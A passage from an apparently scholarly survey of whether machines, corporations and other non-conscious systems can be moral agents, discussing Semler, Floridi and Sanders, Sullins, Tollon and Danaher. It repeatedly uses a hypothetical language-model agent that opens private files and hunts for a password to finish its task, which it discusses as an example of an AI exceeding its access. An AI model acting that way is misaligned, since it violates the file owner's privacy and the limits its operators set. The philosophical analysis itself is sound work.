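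Feeling seems more important when we consider how someone receives blame. Semler describes a zombie that has harmed somebody. It can give its reasons, explain why they did not justify the harm, and offer compensation, but it does not know what being harmed feels like. She thinks it is unclear why this should stop us from holding it responsible. If blame is a demand for explanation and repair, the zombie can meet it. But people who confront a friend over a betrayal usually want him to feel bad about it, and the zombie cannot. Similarly, Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would only be a show of punishment, because losing one's freedom is a punishment only for a being that values it.

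The case for requiring consciousness is strongest if responsibility means being a fitting target of remorse or suffering, and much weaker if it means having to answer for what one did. Semler accepts that her argument will not convince people who hold emotion-based theories, and says they may even take it as a reason to prefer those theories.

In its bolder form, her conclusion is that if engineers gave a robot every relevant capacity that is possible without consciousness, the robot would be a moral agent. More cautiously, she claims only to have shifted the burden of proof, not to have shown that consciousness is unnecessary. Defenders of the requirement must then explain either why a being without consciousness can't properly meet her criteria, or which further capacity that moral agents need requires consciousness.

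Véliz's arguments support only the cautious reading. She tries to meet the burden of proof by claiming that only beings with feelings can value things. The claim is not obviously wrong, but it remains an assertion unless someone can explain why a state that guides conduct exactly as a value does would not be a value.

### Corporations

Corporations look like existing examples of moral agents that are not conscious. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the idea that groups can be agents in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions:

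1. It faces a choice that matters morally, in which it could do right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge the options.
3. It has the control that it needs to choose between them.

The corporation that hid the defect appears to meet all three criteria. It could tell its customers or keep quiet, it had its engineers' finding about the defect, and its staff would have carried out either decision.

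List and Pettit use a problem about voting to answer the objection that the company's judgement is just what most of its directors think. Suppose the company's rule is that it may keep a defect quiet if and only if injuries are unlikely and customers already know how to avoid them. Three directors consider the case.

| Director | Are injuries unlikely? | Do customers know how to avoid them? | May the company keep quiet? |
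|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nina | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director has applied the rule correctly. But if the board decides every question by majority, it will hold that both conditions are true and that the company may not keep quiet, which contradicts its own rule. List and Pettit proved more generally that if a group decides each of several logically connected questions in the same way, using only the votes on that question and counting all members equally, some combinations of votes will make its judgements inconsistent or incomplete.

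A group that wants to act on consistent judgements must therefore sometimes depart from what most of its members think. The board might vote only on the two conditions and then apply the rule to the results. The company would then keep quiet, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. If there were a third condition, for example that any injury would be minor, each director could reject a different one, and the company would keep quiet even though all three thought it should tell its customers.

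In that case each director could truthfully say that he or she had opposed the decision, which may suggest that the company itself did wrong. One could still blame the directors for following a procedure that led to a result none of them accepted, since they could have stopped to reconsider and didn't.

Even if the company is a moral agent, it contains conscious people. Semler expects defenders of the consciousness requirement to say that consciousness is still necessary because it gives rise to the group's agency. She therefore does not rely on corporations, and argues directly that there could be moral agents that contain no consciousness.

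To see what the members' consciousness contributes, suppose the company replaces its directors one at a time with programs that judge the evidence just as well, then replaces everyone else who has a say in the same way. Its decisions stay the same. Someone who agrees with Véliz must say that the company stopped being a moral agent when the last person with a say left. That isn't absurd, since nobody in the company would then care whether customers got hurt. But it implies that the company's moral agency always came from its members, which is hard to reconcile with the case in which the company did what every director opposed.

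### Checking for consciousness

Anyone who requires consciousness has to find out which beings are conscious. Some philosophers think that this difficulty refutes the requirement. Gudmunsen sets out their argument in this way:

1. We do not know whether other agents are conscious.
2. If we do not know this, our judgements about who is a moral agent cannot depend on it.
3. If those judgements cannot depend on it, consciousness is not a condition of moral agency.
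4. Therefore, consciousness is not a condition of moral agency.

The first premise is too sceptical about people, because their similarity to us is good evidence that they are conscious. Gudmunsen accepts this and limits the argument to non-humans. Experts disagree about whether fish feel pain, and we have no special ability to read the minds of creatures very unlike us. Marc Champagne points out that viewers of *Star Trek* do not hesitate to see the alien Worf as a fitting target of praise and blame. Gudmunsen replies that Worf is an actor in facial prosthetics, and doubts that viewers would be so sure if the alien were a gas.

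Himma argues that we can't infer what moral agency is from what we can know. If moral agency requires consciousness, he says, we are justified in calling something a moral agent only if we are justified in calling it conscious. Dung makes a similar point about moral status by comparing it with water, which would still be H2O even if nobody could test for it.

Gudmunsen answers by imagining a planet where half of the watery stuff is H2O and half is another substance, and nobody can ever tell them apart. The people there would use "water" for both, so it would be wrong to call half of their uses mistaken. But consciousness differs from this hidden chemistry because each of us is acquainted with at least one case of it. We can therefore mean something definite when we wonder whether a fish feels pain, even if we never find out.

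To support the narrower argument about non-humans, Gudmunsen adds that a good theory of moral agency should explain all the candidates for it, and that a condition we can check only in humans is unjustifiably human-centred. It seems too strong to require that we can check the condition in non-humans. We may never find out whether a long-dead chess player let his son win, but he did so only if he meant to lose. Similarly, a theory can specify what would make a machine a moral agent without giving us a way to check whether a machine is one.

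Another, more fundamental argument for the narrower version draws on David Papineau and Peter Carruthers, who think that our concept of consciousness may not pick out one property. When we are conscious, our brains have both a certain functional organisation and a certain kind of neural activity, and nothing in how we use the word "conscious" decides which of them it refers to. An animal, or presumably a machine, that had only the functional organisation would then be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not, and no experiment could settle the matter. The argument depends on contested assumptions, including that consciousness is entirely physical.

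The difficulty of checking whether a machine is conscious is a serious practical objection to requiring consciousness, even if it proves nothing about what moral agency is. Someone who has to decide today whether to treat a machine as a moral agent cannot use a condition that nobody can test. In response, Véliz puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that machines feel. She admits that she cannot prove that an algorithm or a rock has no experience, but thinks there is not enough evidence to suggest that either does.

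Dropping the consciousness requirement would only partly solve the problem of telling whether a machine is a moral agent. Semler says that it makes artificial moral agency easier to investigate, since we no longer have to define or detect consciousness. But her criteria include beliefs, desires and understanding, and the experiments on language models show how hard it is to tell whether a machine has those. Floridi and Sanders, whose view requires no mental states, also object that intentional states are hard to check for.

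### Agents that nobody can wrong

Philosophers have traditionally taken all moral agents to be moral patients too, but Semler thinks her argument may allow for moral agents that nobody can wrong. Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems are agents of any kind, but they also leave open the possibility that future systems could have a limited form of moral agency without consciousness.

One might argue that such an agent is impossible:

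1. Others can blame any moral agent.
2. If others can blame an agent, they can blame it for something it didn't do.
3. Blaming an agent for something it didn't do wrongs that agent.
4. Therefore, others can wrong any moral agent.

The weak point is premise 3. False blame usually wrongs people because it hurts them, damages their reputation or deprives them of something they care about. If nothing can go well or badly for a machine, falsely accusing it would be a mistake and might harm people who depend on it, but it is unclear whether it would wrong the machine. Someone who thinks we owe the truth to anyone who can reason with us would disagree, because on that view the machine's ability to give and understand reasons gives it a claim to fair treatment, whether or not it feels anything. Semler notes that some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness. On those accounts, her robot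 would have some rights.

Semler argues in her thesis that an agent without consciousness can be a moral agent but cannot play some parts in the moral community. On this view, if we object to a robot judge passing sentence, we have to explain why the decision needs someone who can feel, rather than simply deny that the robot is a moral agent. One possible reason is that a person facing ten years in prison may be entitled to a judge who could know what losing ten years is like.

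If the language-model agent met all of Semler's criteria but felt nothing, it could wrong the owner of the private files by reading them. On the view that only conscious beings are moral patients, the owner could read or delete everything the agent had written without wronging the agent.

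## Moral agency without a mind: Floridi and Sanders

Semler's robot feels nothing, but it has beliefs and desires and understands why acts are wrong. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders do not require even these. They argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality", and they reach it using a method from computer science for describing systems.

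### Levels of abstraction

People have often tried to define "agent" by listing necessary and sufficient conditions, but they still disagree. Floridi and Sanders think this is partly because people describe things in different ways without saying which. To ask whether a machine could think, Alan Turing first fixed what the judge would observe, a typed conversation, and then said what would count as success. Floridi and Sanders want to do the same for agency.

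A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a range of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. Suppose three people are looking at a second-hand car. One considers its alarm, where it is kept and how many owners it has had. A mechanic considers the condition of the engine, the paint and the seats, and an insurer considers running costs, market value and the price of spare parts. Each describes the same car at a different level of abstraction, and none of them is mistaken. A buyer who considers everything the first two do is using a lower, or more concrete, level than either.

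### Three properties of an agent

If all we observe is whether something produces an effect, a person is no different from an earthquake. Floridi and Sanders therefore choose a level that also shows how a system changes. They treat anything they describe as a system that has states and moves between them according to transition rules. In simplified notation, with s for the state, x for a stimulus from the environment and f for the rule:

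s′ = f(s, x)

An agent must have three properties at the chosen level:

- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, and can act on its environment in turn.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rule f by which its state changes, as a result of its interactions.

"Autonomy" here means the ability to change state unprompted, which is much less than choosing one's own goals. A pendulum is autonomous in this sense because it keeps moving with nobody touching it, but it does not respond or adapt. The thermostat responds to the room but never changes its state unprompted, so it is not an agent.

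### A machine made of matchboxes

Floridi and Sanders's main example is Menace, a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. Donald Michie built it from matchboxes and beads and described it in 1961. Each of its about 300 boxes represents a position in which Menace might have to move, and holds beads whose colours stand for the legal moves. To make a move, the operator opens the box for the current position and takes out a bead at random. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads used in that game. If it ties, the operator puts each bead back with one more of the same colour, and if it wins, with three more.

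Suppose the box for the empty board starts with four beads each for the centre, a corner and an edge. Menace then has a 4 in 12 chance of opening in the centre, or 33%. If it opens there and wins, the box gains three centre beads, and the chance of opening there again rises to 7 in 15, or 47%. If it next opens in a corner and loses, a corner bead is removed, and the chance of opening in the centre rises to 7 in 14, or 50%. After enough games with these adjustments, Menace stops losing.

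Whether Menace is an agent depends on what we observe.

| Level | Observables | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | The board after each move, and the result | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tournament | A long series of games and results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System | The games, the boxes and the instructions for using them | Yes | Yes | No | No |

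Nothing in a single game shows that Menace will play differently next time. Over a tournament, we can see its way of choosing moves change. But if we look inside the boxes, we see that the rule has stayed the same: draw a bead at random, then add or remove beads after the game. Only the contents of the boxes, which are part of the machine's state, have changed.

We can describe any system that learns as following a fixed rule. If θ stands for the numbers of beads, someone watching the tournament sees a rule f_θ that changes whenever θ does. Someone who counts θ as part of the state sees one unchanging rule that turns old positions and bead counts into new ones. We could describe a person in the same way if we knew enough about her brain. A system is therefore adaptable only at levels of abstraction that leave out some of what goes on inside it.

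The language-model agent has the same ambiguity. An observer who sees only its commands and their results may notice that it begins to handle files differently after a few error messages, but one who also sees the model's parameters and all the text it receives at each step sees a fixed rule that turns text into probabilities.

### From agent to moral agent

Floridi and Sanders call an action morally qualifiable if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and they define a moral agent as an agent capable of such actions. They ask us to imagine watching two agents, H and W, through a hospital security camera. Both record facts about patients' health, make decisions without waiting for a prompt, and revise their procedures when treatments fail. H kills a patient and W cures one. One is a human being and the other is a program. They argue that if we cannot tell which is which, we should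 accept that both are moral agents.

This does not follow. A photograph may not show whether a glass contains wine or grape juice, but only the wine is alcoholic. Similarly, H and W may look the same on camera and still differ, and the question is whether that difference matters to moral agency.

Floridi and Sanders consider several objections to counting the program as a moral agent. The first is that it has no goals. They reply that we can add goal-directed behaviour to the list of observables, and the program may still qualify. The second is that it has no intentional states. They reply that we can't observe such states directly, even in people, and need to ask about them only when we want to know whether an agent is responsible. The third is that it is not free. They reply that the program, like a person, could have acted differently if it had chosen differently.

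The answer about goals is good, but the other two are weaker. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, reply that we do not feel other people's pain either, yet it is central to our moral judgements. The answer about freedom assumes that the program chooses. Menace would have moved differently if another bead had come out of the box, but this gives it no more freedom than a roulette wheel.

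### Judging by a threshold

Floridi and Sanders propose judging an agent's conduct by a threshold. A threshold function takes the values of the observables and returns a single value, and people agree in advance on a tolerance, the highest value they will accept. An agent is morally good if all its actions stay within the tolerance, and morally evil if at least one exceeds it.

Consider an email filter that learns its user's preferences. Let the function be the percentage of messages it misclassifies in a week, and let the tolerance be 2%. In its first week the filter receives 500 messages, blocks three genuine ones and lets through four unwanted ones. Its value is 7/500, or 1.4%, which is acceptable. The next week it makes 12 mistakes in 400 messages, or 3%, which exceeds the tolerance, so the filter counts as morally evil.

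The threshold grew out of earlier work. In *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders had argued that autonomous software produces a hybrid kind of evil, distinct from both moral evil, which people do, such as war and torture, and natural evil, such as floods and earthquakes. At that stage, a single misfiled message was enough to make the filter's action bad. The threshold allows some errors, which suits a system that is still learning.

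But a blocked newsletter counts the same in the percentage as a blocked letter about a cancer test. If we gave the letter more weight, someone would have to decide how much. Floridi and Sanders accept that people must use ethical judgement to set the tolerance. They also think that thresholds for human conduct are only partly quantifiable and usually depend on consensus. So the filter does no moral thinking, and nearly all of it happens when people choose the function and the tolerance.

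### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders concede that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program. They think it can be a moral agent anyway, because they separate accountability from responsibility. In their terms, an agent is accountable for a morally good or evil outcome if it is the source of that outcome, and responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. This usage is unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two notions sometimes overlap, and Himma thinks even accountability makes sense only for conscious beings.

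They offer three examples of the separation:

- Parents judge a small child's behaviour as good or bad before the child is old enough to be responsible.
- A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of something good, though to the dog it is a game.
- Oedipus tried not to kill his father and did not mean to marry his mother. He is not to blame, but he is still the source of what happened.

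On this account the three-year-old is accountable for hitting her brother but not responsible for it, which is close to how her parents treat her. A corporation can be a moral agent too. It interacts with its employees and other organisations, changes for internal reasons, and adapts its strategy to experience.

Floridi and Sanders think sanctions for programs make sense because programs can be accountable. They model these sanctions on how societies treat people.

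| Sanction for a person | Counterpart for a program |
|---|---|
| Mild social censure, to monitor and change behaviour | Monitoring and modification, in other words maintenance |
| Isolation | Removal to a disconnected part of the network |
| Capital punishment | Deletion without a backup |

They point out that antivirus software already works similarly when it repairs, quarantines or deletes an infected file. They also review the code of ethics that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, adopted in 1992, and find that all but one of its 16 guidelines make sense for programs. The exception is the duty to improve public understanding, which they doubt one could reasonably expect of a human software engineer either. They suggest that societies may eventually need agencies to police programs, much as they needed police and courts for people.

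Their motive is partly practical. Teams write software, managers decide what it should do, and much of it relies on components from elsewhere. Programs also interact in ways that nobody foresaw. When something goes wrong, there may be no individual to blame, so Floridi and Sanders want to identify and correct the source of the harm without first finding a culprit.

### What else would be a moral agent?

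Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, criticises Floridi and Sanders's three criteria and their examples, and concludes that the level at which they define moral agents is too artificial and too simple to characterise morality. Rivers show why one might think so. A river rises when it rains. Over decades it may shift its course even when nothing outside it has changed, and it may cut a new channel, so that the same rainfall later floods a different village. At a level of abstraction that includes rainfall, the river's course and floods, the river seems to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Because it can also drown people, it is a moral agent by Floridi and Sanders's definition.

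Floridi and Sanders would not welcome the result that a river can be an agent. They compare correcting a harmful program to building higher banks along a river, and say that neither punishes anybody. They also hold that most things are not agents at any level of abstraction. That may be true of a rock, but a few observables were enough to find a level at which the river is an agent.

The requirement that an agent be able to cause good or evil doesn't exclude much either. Menace would become a moral agent if somebody bet their savings on its games, though nothing about the machine would have changed. Johnson's and Powers's definitions have the same weakness. Floridi and Sanders's best reply is that nobody gains anything by describing a river as an agent, since we can learn all we need to know from an ordinary account of erosion. But then the choice of level of abstraction, rather than the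 three criteria, determines what is a moral agent.

### Who chooses the level?

Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, make the best-known objection to that choice. According to Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, they argue that if a thing can be a moral agent at one level and not at another, moral agency becomes relative to how we describe it. They think morality already belongs to a particular level, with its own concepts and criteria, so claiming that we can extend moral concepts to machines by moving to another level begs the question.

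Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, replies that the choice of a level of abstraction is not a matter of taste, because a level is right or wrong only for a given purpose. A child can treat his father's shoes as ships, but Columbus needed a different description of a ship to reach America. Nor does choosing to describe water by its chemical composition make it subjective that water is H₂O.

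The comparison with water doesn't help with Menace, though. Water is still H₂O, and still a liquid, even if we learn the position of every molecule. But Menace stops being an agent when we move from the tournament level to the system level, which contains everything we observe at the tournament level plus the boxes and the instructions. Floridi and Sanders even say that a level that hides the code is appropriate for most modern software, because its users cannot inspect the code. This seems to imply that a company could make its program a moral agent by keeping the code secret. Floridi and Sanders could answer that someone who knows the code may still choose the tournament level if it suits her purpose, but then we need to know which purposes matter.

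Floridi says the issue is whether anyone can offer a better level of abstraction, and complains that critics explain autonomy by even more obscure notions, such as freedom and intentionality. We cannot do without these notions, even if they are obscure. At a level without intentions, Jones's death in Powers's example might look the same whether Smith struck Jones deliberately or tripped. A level that includes the agent's reasons is better for judging conduct morally. Floridi and Sanders could say that reasons bear only on responsibility. If so, knowing that something is a moral agent in their sense helps us very little in judging what it did.

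Johnson and Miller also worry that some levels of abstraction hide people's role. If we observe only the language-model agent's commands, the agent is the source of the intrusion into the private files. If we also observe the training process and access permissions, we can see that a company rewarded certain behaviour and that somebody left the folder open to the program. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who stops at the first may never ask about the company.

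*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* develops this point by distinguishing the user's level from the designer's. It models a program as controlled by a table that determines what it does. The paper argues that if the program can't modify its table, the designer's level shows how it differs from a human being. Such a program is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Even if a program can rewrite its table and learn, the designer keeps a strong responsibility.

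Floridi and Sanders do not deny that designers have duties, and Floridi regards information ethics as addressed partly to the people who create artificial agents and the environments they act in. But he also says the theory has the advantage of making us less likely to "assign responsibility at any cost" because we feel we must find a human agent. This restraint is sensible when no human is at fault, but when someone is, it could help the firm that built the system avoid responsibility.

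### Malfunction by another name

The sanctions that Floridi and Sanders propose for programs are ones we already apply to cars. If a car's brakes fail, its maker recalls it, repairs it or scraps it, and we don't think the car is accountable for anything. Their moral example, adapted from Menace, makes the problem worse. They imagine a commercial game in which people play against a program like Menace, and say that the program behaves unethically if it still loses after a certain number of games, because people might stop buying the game. It is hard to see what is unethical about losing at noughts and crosses, since it shows only that the program is not good enough to sell.

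Floridi and Sanders use the examples of the child, the dog and Oedipus to argue that we can evaluate agents who are not responsible. But parents who tell a child that hitting is wrong hope that she will come to understand why, and they would be alarmed if they could only adjust her behaviour. The story of Oedipus is tragic because he finds out what he has done and is horrified. In both cases it matters that the agent has a mind, or is developing moral understanding. The dog is a better example, since it does not know that it is saving anybody, but we are grateful to it partly because it enjoys our praise.

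A program that learns still differs in some way from a faulty brake. An engineer can usually trace a brake's failure to a worn part or a design mistake, but a program may do harm because of what it learned after its release, even when every part works as its makers intended. To prevent further harm, we have to study how this particular program has come to behave, and change that. "Accountability" is a possible name for this, but here it would mean only that the correction has to be made in the program, not that the program owes anyone an account.

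### Agency without intelligence

Floridi has since applied similar ideas to ChatGPT and other large language models in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023). Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, quotes the editorial's main claim, "We have liberated agency from intelligence", and its suggestion that ChatGPT can learn and improve its behaviour without being intelligent. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's summary of a lecture by Floridi, AI systems act effectively, solve problems and have serious consequences, but have no understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. Floridi proposes that we stop debating whether AI really thinks and ask what kind of agency it has.

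These later statements are mostly about agency, not moral agency. But if the systems really act, and their acts can do good or harm, they are moral agents by the 2004 definition, as long as they also have the three properties. Menace is clearly a related case, since it learned from the results of its games and nobody would call a pile of matchboxes intelligent. So it is odd that the editorial, on Carrigan's account, treats ChatGPT's training by reinforcement learning as the first case of such learning. The novelty may be how much a system can now do by learning this way.

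Carrigan objects that ChatGPT is an engineering project that firms constantly monitor and direct, with billions of dollars at stake, rather than a free-standing system that improves itself. Johnson and Miller's worry applies here too, because someone who observes only a conversation with ChatGPT cannot see the firm behind it. One could also object that the model works together with a person who asks the questions and judges the answers, so the combined agent includes the person's intelligence. This second objection is much weaker against a language-model agent that works through a long task alone.

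Wong (2025) includes Floridi's editorial among works that assume artificial systems are agents that can act, without asking whether or how this is possible. This would be unfair as a criticism of the whole theory, because the 2004 paper gives explicit criteria. But the criteria describe how a system changes and leave open whether a system that changes in these ways acts. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri press this point. Like Davidson, they hold that behaviour counts as action only if the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions explain it. A hiring program may make decisions with serious moral consequences, but this does not show that it understands justice or harm.

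### Moral roles and moral agents

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri conclude that Floridi confuses having a moral role with being a moral agent. A system that prompts drivers to fasten their seat belts and an algorithm that removes racial discrimination from loan decisions both improve people's lives. They therefore have a moral role, but neither is a moral agent in the strict sense. Brey (2014) proposes the term "moral factor" for any component of a network that has moral implications, as an alternative to calling artefacts moral agents. Semler similarly objects that definitions like Floridi and Sanders's revise the concept of moral agency.

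Floridi thinks that ethics should not defer to intuition. In *The Ethics of Information* he observes that we accept that whales are not fish and that the earth is moving at great speed, though neither is intuitive. He also believes that there is probably more moral agency in governments, companies and other groups than in the lives of millions of individuals. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri expect defenders of the theory to say that its critics are holding on to a human-centred view. They answer that the mental conditions for agency come from an analysis of what an action is. Their answer is fair, because the conditions would not exclude a robot or an alien that had beliefs and intentions.

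The comparison with whales helps Floridi less than it seems to. Biologists moved whales out of the class of fish because whales breathe air and suckle their young, and the new classification explained more than the old one. Floridi and Sanders put children, dogs, companies and email filters in one class because they all learn and can be sources of good or harm. This class is useful for deciding what to monitor and when to switch it off, but much less useful for working out who, if anyone, owes an apology.

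Their definition also leaves unclear to whom moral standards for programs are addressed. A rule that an email filter may misclassify at most 2% of messages is an instruction to its engineers, since the filter cannot read it. A language-model agent can read a rule against opening other people's files, and may act differently as a result. Whether it follows the rule as a person does, or the rule works only as another setting, depends on the agent's beliefs and understanding, which Floridi and Sanders leave out of their definition.

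## Behaving like a moral agent as grounds for being counted as one

Floridi and Sanders leave mental states out of their definition partly because nobody can observe them. One could instead keep mental states in the definition and use behaviour to judge whether a machine has them. We seem to do this with people. For example, we blame a neighbour for letting his dog bite the postman without examining the neighbour's brain.

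### The argument from other minds

Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, turns this practice against Johnson, who requires a moral agent to have beliefs, desires and an intending to act. We cannot open someone's skull and see an intention, so we rely on what people say and do. Tollon thinks it is unjustified to hold machines to a standard that we could not meet ourselves. The argument runs roughly as follows:

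1. Our evidence that other people have minds is their behaviour.
2. This evidence justifies us in counting them as moral agents.
3. A machine could behave as they do.
4. If it did, we would have the same evidence about the machine.
5. Therefore, we would be justified in counting it as a moral agent.

The first premise leaves out what we know about what people and animals are made of, as Smids (2020) points out in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*. I know that a blow hurts me, and that a dog has nerves and a brain much like mine because we share ancestors. According to Smids, most philosophers think that we know about other minds by inferring the best explanation of behaviour and these other facts together. If a mother gives her child fruit and says she wants the child to grow up healthy, the best explanation is that she loves the child and believes that fruit is healthy. If a machine did and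 said the same, there might be a better explanation, such as that its makers wanted it to sound like a mother.

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "counting it as a moral agent" could mean three things. Suppose a shopkeeper is looking at a banknote.

- **Evidence.** The look of the note is evidence that a bank issued it. If the note is a perfect forgery, it is reasonable for her to accept it, but she is mistaken. Behaviour might be evidence of a mind in this way.
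- **Constitution.** With a raffle ticket, carrying the right number may be all it takes to be a winning ticket. Similarly, behaving in certain ways might be all that moral agency consists in. A machine that behaved perfectly could not then be an imitation.
- **Obligation.** The shop may require its staff to accept any note that passes the checks, whatever they privately suspect. Behaviour might oblige us to act as if a machine had a mind, even if we doubt that it has one.

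Tollon argues that moral agency does not require mental states, because nobody can prove that other people have them. But Johnson requires that an agent have intentions, not that anyone be able to prove it. As Himma said about consciousness, what moral agency requires does not depend on what we can know. Proof is also too high a standard, since we are justified in believing many things we cannot prove, including that other people have minds.

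### Sullins's three questions about robots

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, argues that a robot need not be a person to be a moral agent. Building on Floridi and Sanders, he asks three questions about the robot and counts it as a moral agent if the answer to all three is yes.

Sullins's autonomy criterion requires only that no other agent directly control the robot. This excludes remotely controlled machines such as the Predator drone. Sullins also excludes NASA's Mars rovers, although Berkich's account of how two of them chose their own routes suggests that the boundary is blurry.

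For its behaviour to count as intentional, a robot must act in ways so complex that we are forced to explain them by a disposition or "intention" to do good or harm. Its actions must seem deliberate, but they need not be intentional in any philosophically rigorous sense.

For Sullins, a robot is in a position of responsibility if we can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent. His example is a robot that cares for elderly patients. It meets this condition if it fills a nurse's role and we can explain what it does only by ascribing to it the belief that it has a duty to its patients. The belief may be merely apparent, provided that it guides how the robot deals with moral problems.

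Sullins defends the modest requirement of autonomy against Selmer Bringsjord, whose laboratory built its example around a robot called PERI. PERI was programmed either to hold a globe, representing a good act, or to drop it, representing a wrong one. Bringsjord argues that PERI can do only what its program determines unless someone adds a random factor, which would not make it free. Sullins replies that upbringing and culture program people too. The comparison seems weak, since nobody's upbringing settles whether they will drop a particular globe. But he is right that if moral agency required complete independence from outside influences, no human being would have it.

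The phrase "forced to" causes more trouble. Suppose a robot nurse refuses to leave a patient's room when a doctor calls it. A visitor may be able to explain this only by attributing a sense of duty to the robot. Its engineer may know that it ranks alarms by urgency and that the patient's heart monitor outranked the call. If the robot is a moral agent because the visitor cannot explain its behavior otherwise, it would stop being one when the engineer told the visitor about the ranking. Sullins says that we should ask the questions at a "reasonable" level of abstraction, but this again raises the question of who decides which level is reasonable.

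The objection is weaker when applied to a language model. Its developers know the training method and can inspect every parameter, but like the visitor, they often have no better explanation of a particular step than "it was looking for the password". But this may only show that nobody has found the better explanation yet.

The thermostat fails because we can explain what it does without mentioning intentions. The three-year-old meets the condition about intention when she hits her brother, but she only sometimes behaves as if she had responsibilities. Sullins says that when several machines or programs act together we should ask his questions about the group, and he thinks his argument also bears on corporations. The corporation would probably pass, since it is hard to explain why a company keeps a defect file and then hides it without supposing that it believes it has duties to customers.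 The language-model agent has the required autonomy, but the natural explanation of why it opened the private files is that it wanted to finish its task, which is not an intention to do good or harm. Read strictly, the condition about intention would also excuse a careless driver, who means no harm.

Sullins compares robots with guide dogs. When a dog leads a blind person safely through traffic, we praise both the trainer and the dog, so he thinks that "user, tool and victim" is too simple a picture. He admits that no robot of his time or the near future would have a guide dog's mental abilities. Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, challenges the comparison. Even if we accept it, it supports less than Sullins wants, because we praise a guide dog but would not accuse it of betraying its owner if it led her into a canal.

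### Responsible without feeling blame

Tollon adopts Floridi and Sanders's definition, except that he replaces "autonomy" with "independence" from human control, because "autonomy" suggests free will and responsibility. In his example, a drone flies to its target independently but kills civilians because a person entered the wrong location, so the person is to blame.

Tollon then goes further than Floridi and Sanders, who think it would be ridiculous to blame a program. He notes that we blame psychopaths, though many of them may be unmoved by blame and punishment may not improve them. We imprison them anyway, because this protects other people. If psychopaths can be responsible without feeling bad about punishment, he sees no reason to require that feeling of a machine, which we could punish by reprogramming it or turning it off.

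Tollon concedes that it is controversial whether psychopaths are responsible. If they are not, the comparison with machines fails. Protecting the public also does not by itself involve blame. A hospital may isolate a man with a dangerous infection without anyone thinking he has done wrong. A prisoner differs from this patient because he supposedly knew better, so the comparison supports blaming machines only if they can know better too. Tollon's definition leaves out this kind of understanding.

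Tollon's view is attractive in practice because it fills gaps in responsibility. He discusses an example by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a bank uses an algorithm to assess mortgage applications. The bank hides applicants' race from the algorithm, yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling, perhaps because their addresses reveal their race. If nobody at the bank foresaw this, Tollon's view allows us to hold the algorithm responsible. But this would do little for the applicants, because the algorithm has no money to compensate them and no reputation to lose. They would do better to ask why the bank did not check its results.

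### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, offers the most careful argument from behaviour, though its subject is moral patients. He argues as follows:

1. If a robot is roughly equivalent in its behaviour to a being that we agree has significant moral status, we ought to give the robot the same status.
2. Robots can be roughly equivalent in behaviour to such beings.
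3. Therefore, it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

Danaher calls the theory behind the first premise ethical behaviourism. An ethical behaviourist can accept that only beings with feelings have moral status, but holds that behaviour is sufficient evidence of feeling for moral purposes. Danaher says we should therefore treat a zombie, which behaves like us but feels nothing, as we would anyone else, since we could never have evidence good enough to override its behaviour. Unlike some earlier philosophers, he does not reduce minds to behaviour.

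Danaher's best example is a marriage in which you learn, after twenty years, that your spouse comes from the Andromeda galaxy and has a silicon-based body. Your spouse is as loving as ever, and it would be cruel to conclude that he or she no longer matters. Danaher also allows for deception. If a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg, and the next day you see him jumping up and down in the street, you may conclude that he was pretending. But you would be basing that conclusion on more of his behaviour, and Danaher thinks only consistent behaviour could settle the matter for a robot.

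Smids replies that we should use all the evidence we have. He imagines a robot dog that screams and shrinks away when someone kicks it. It might do so because it feels pain, or because its makers built it to simulate the reactions of a dog in pain. The second explanation is much better, because we know that they built it for this purpose and that it has no nerves. For a real dog's reactions, we have no comparable alternative to pain.

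Danaher discusses a similar objection by Michael Hauskeller, and answers that evolution designed us too and that nobody would deny moral status to a genetically engineered baby. This shows that designed beings can matter morally. Smids accepts that, but argues that knowing why a designer produced a behaviour can change what the behaviour is evidence for. For example, a tearful letter from a widow is weaker evidence of grief once you learn that a fundraising agency wrote it.

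The two positions are closer than they seem, because Danaher counts every observable pattern as behaviour, including brain activity. If brain scans count, so should records of what happens inside a robot. If engineers found that a robot dog's scream was a recording that plays whenever a sensor registers enough pressure, Danaher could treat this as behavioural evidence against pain. He would still exclude the makers' intentions, and it is hard to see why, since they are often the quickest guide to what the engineers will find.

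### From patients to agents

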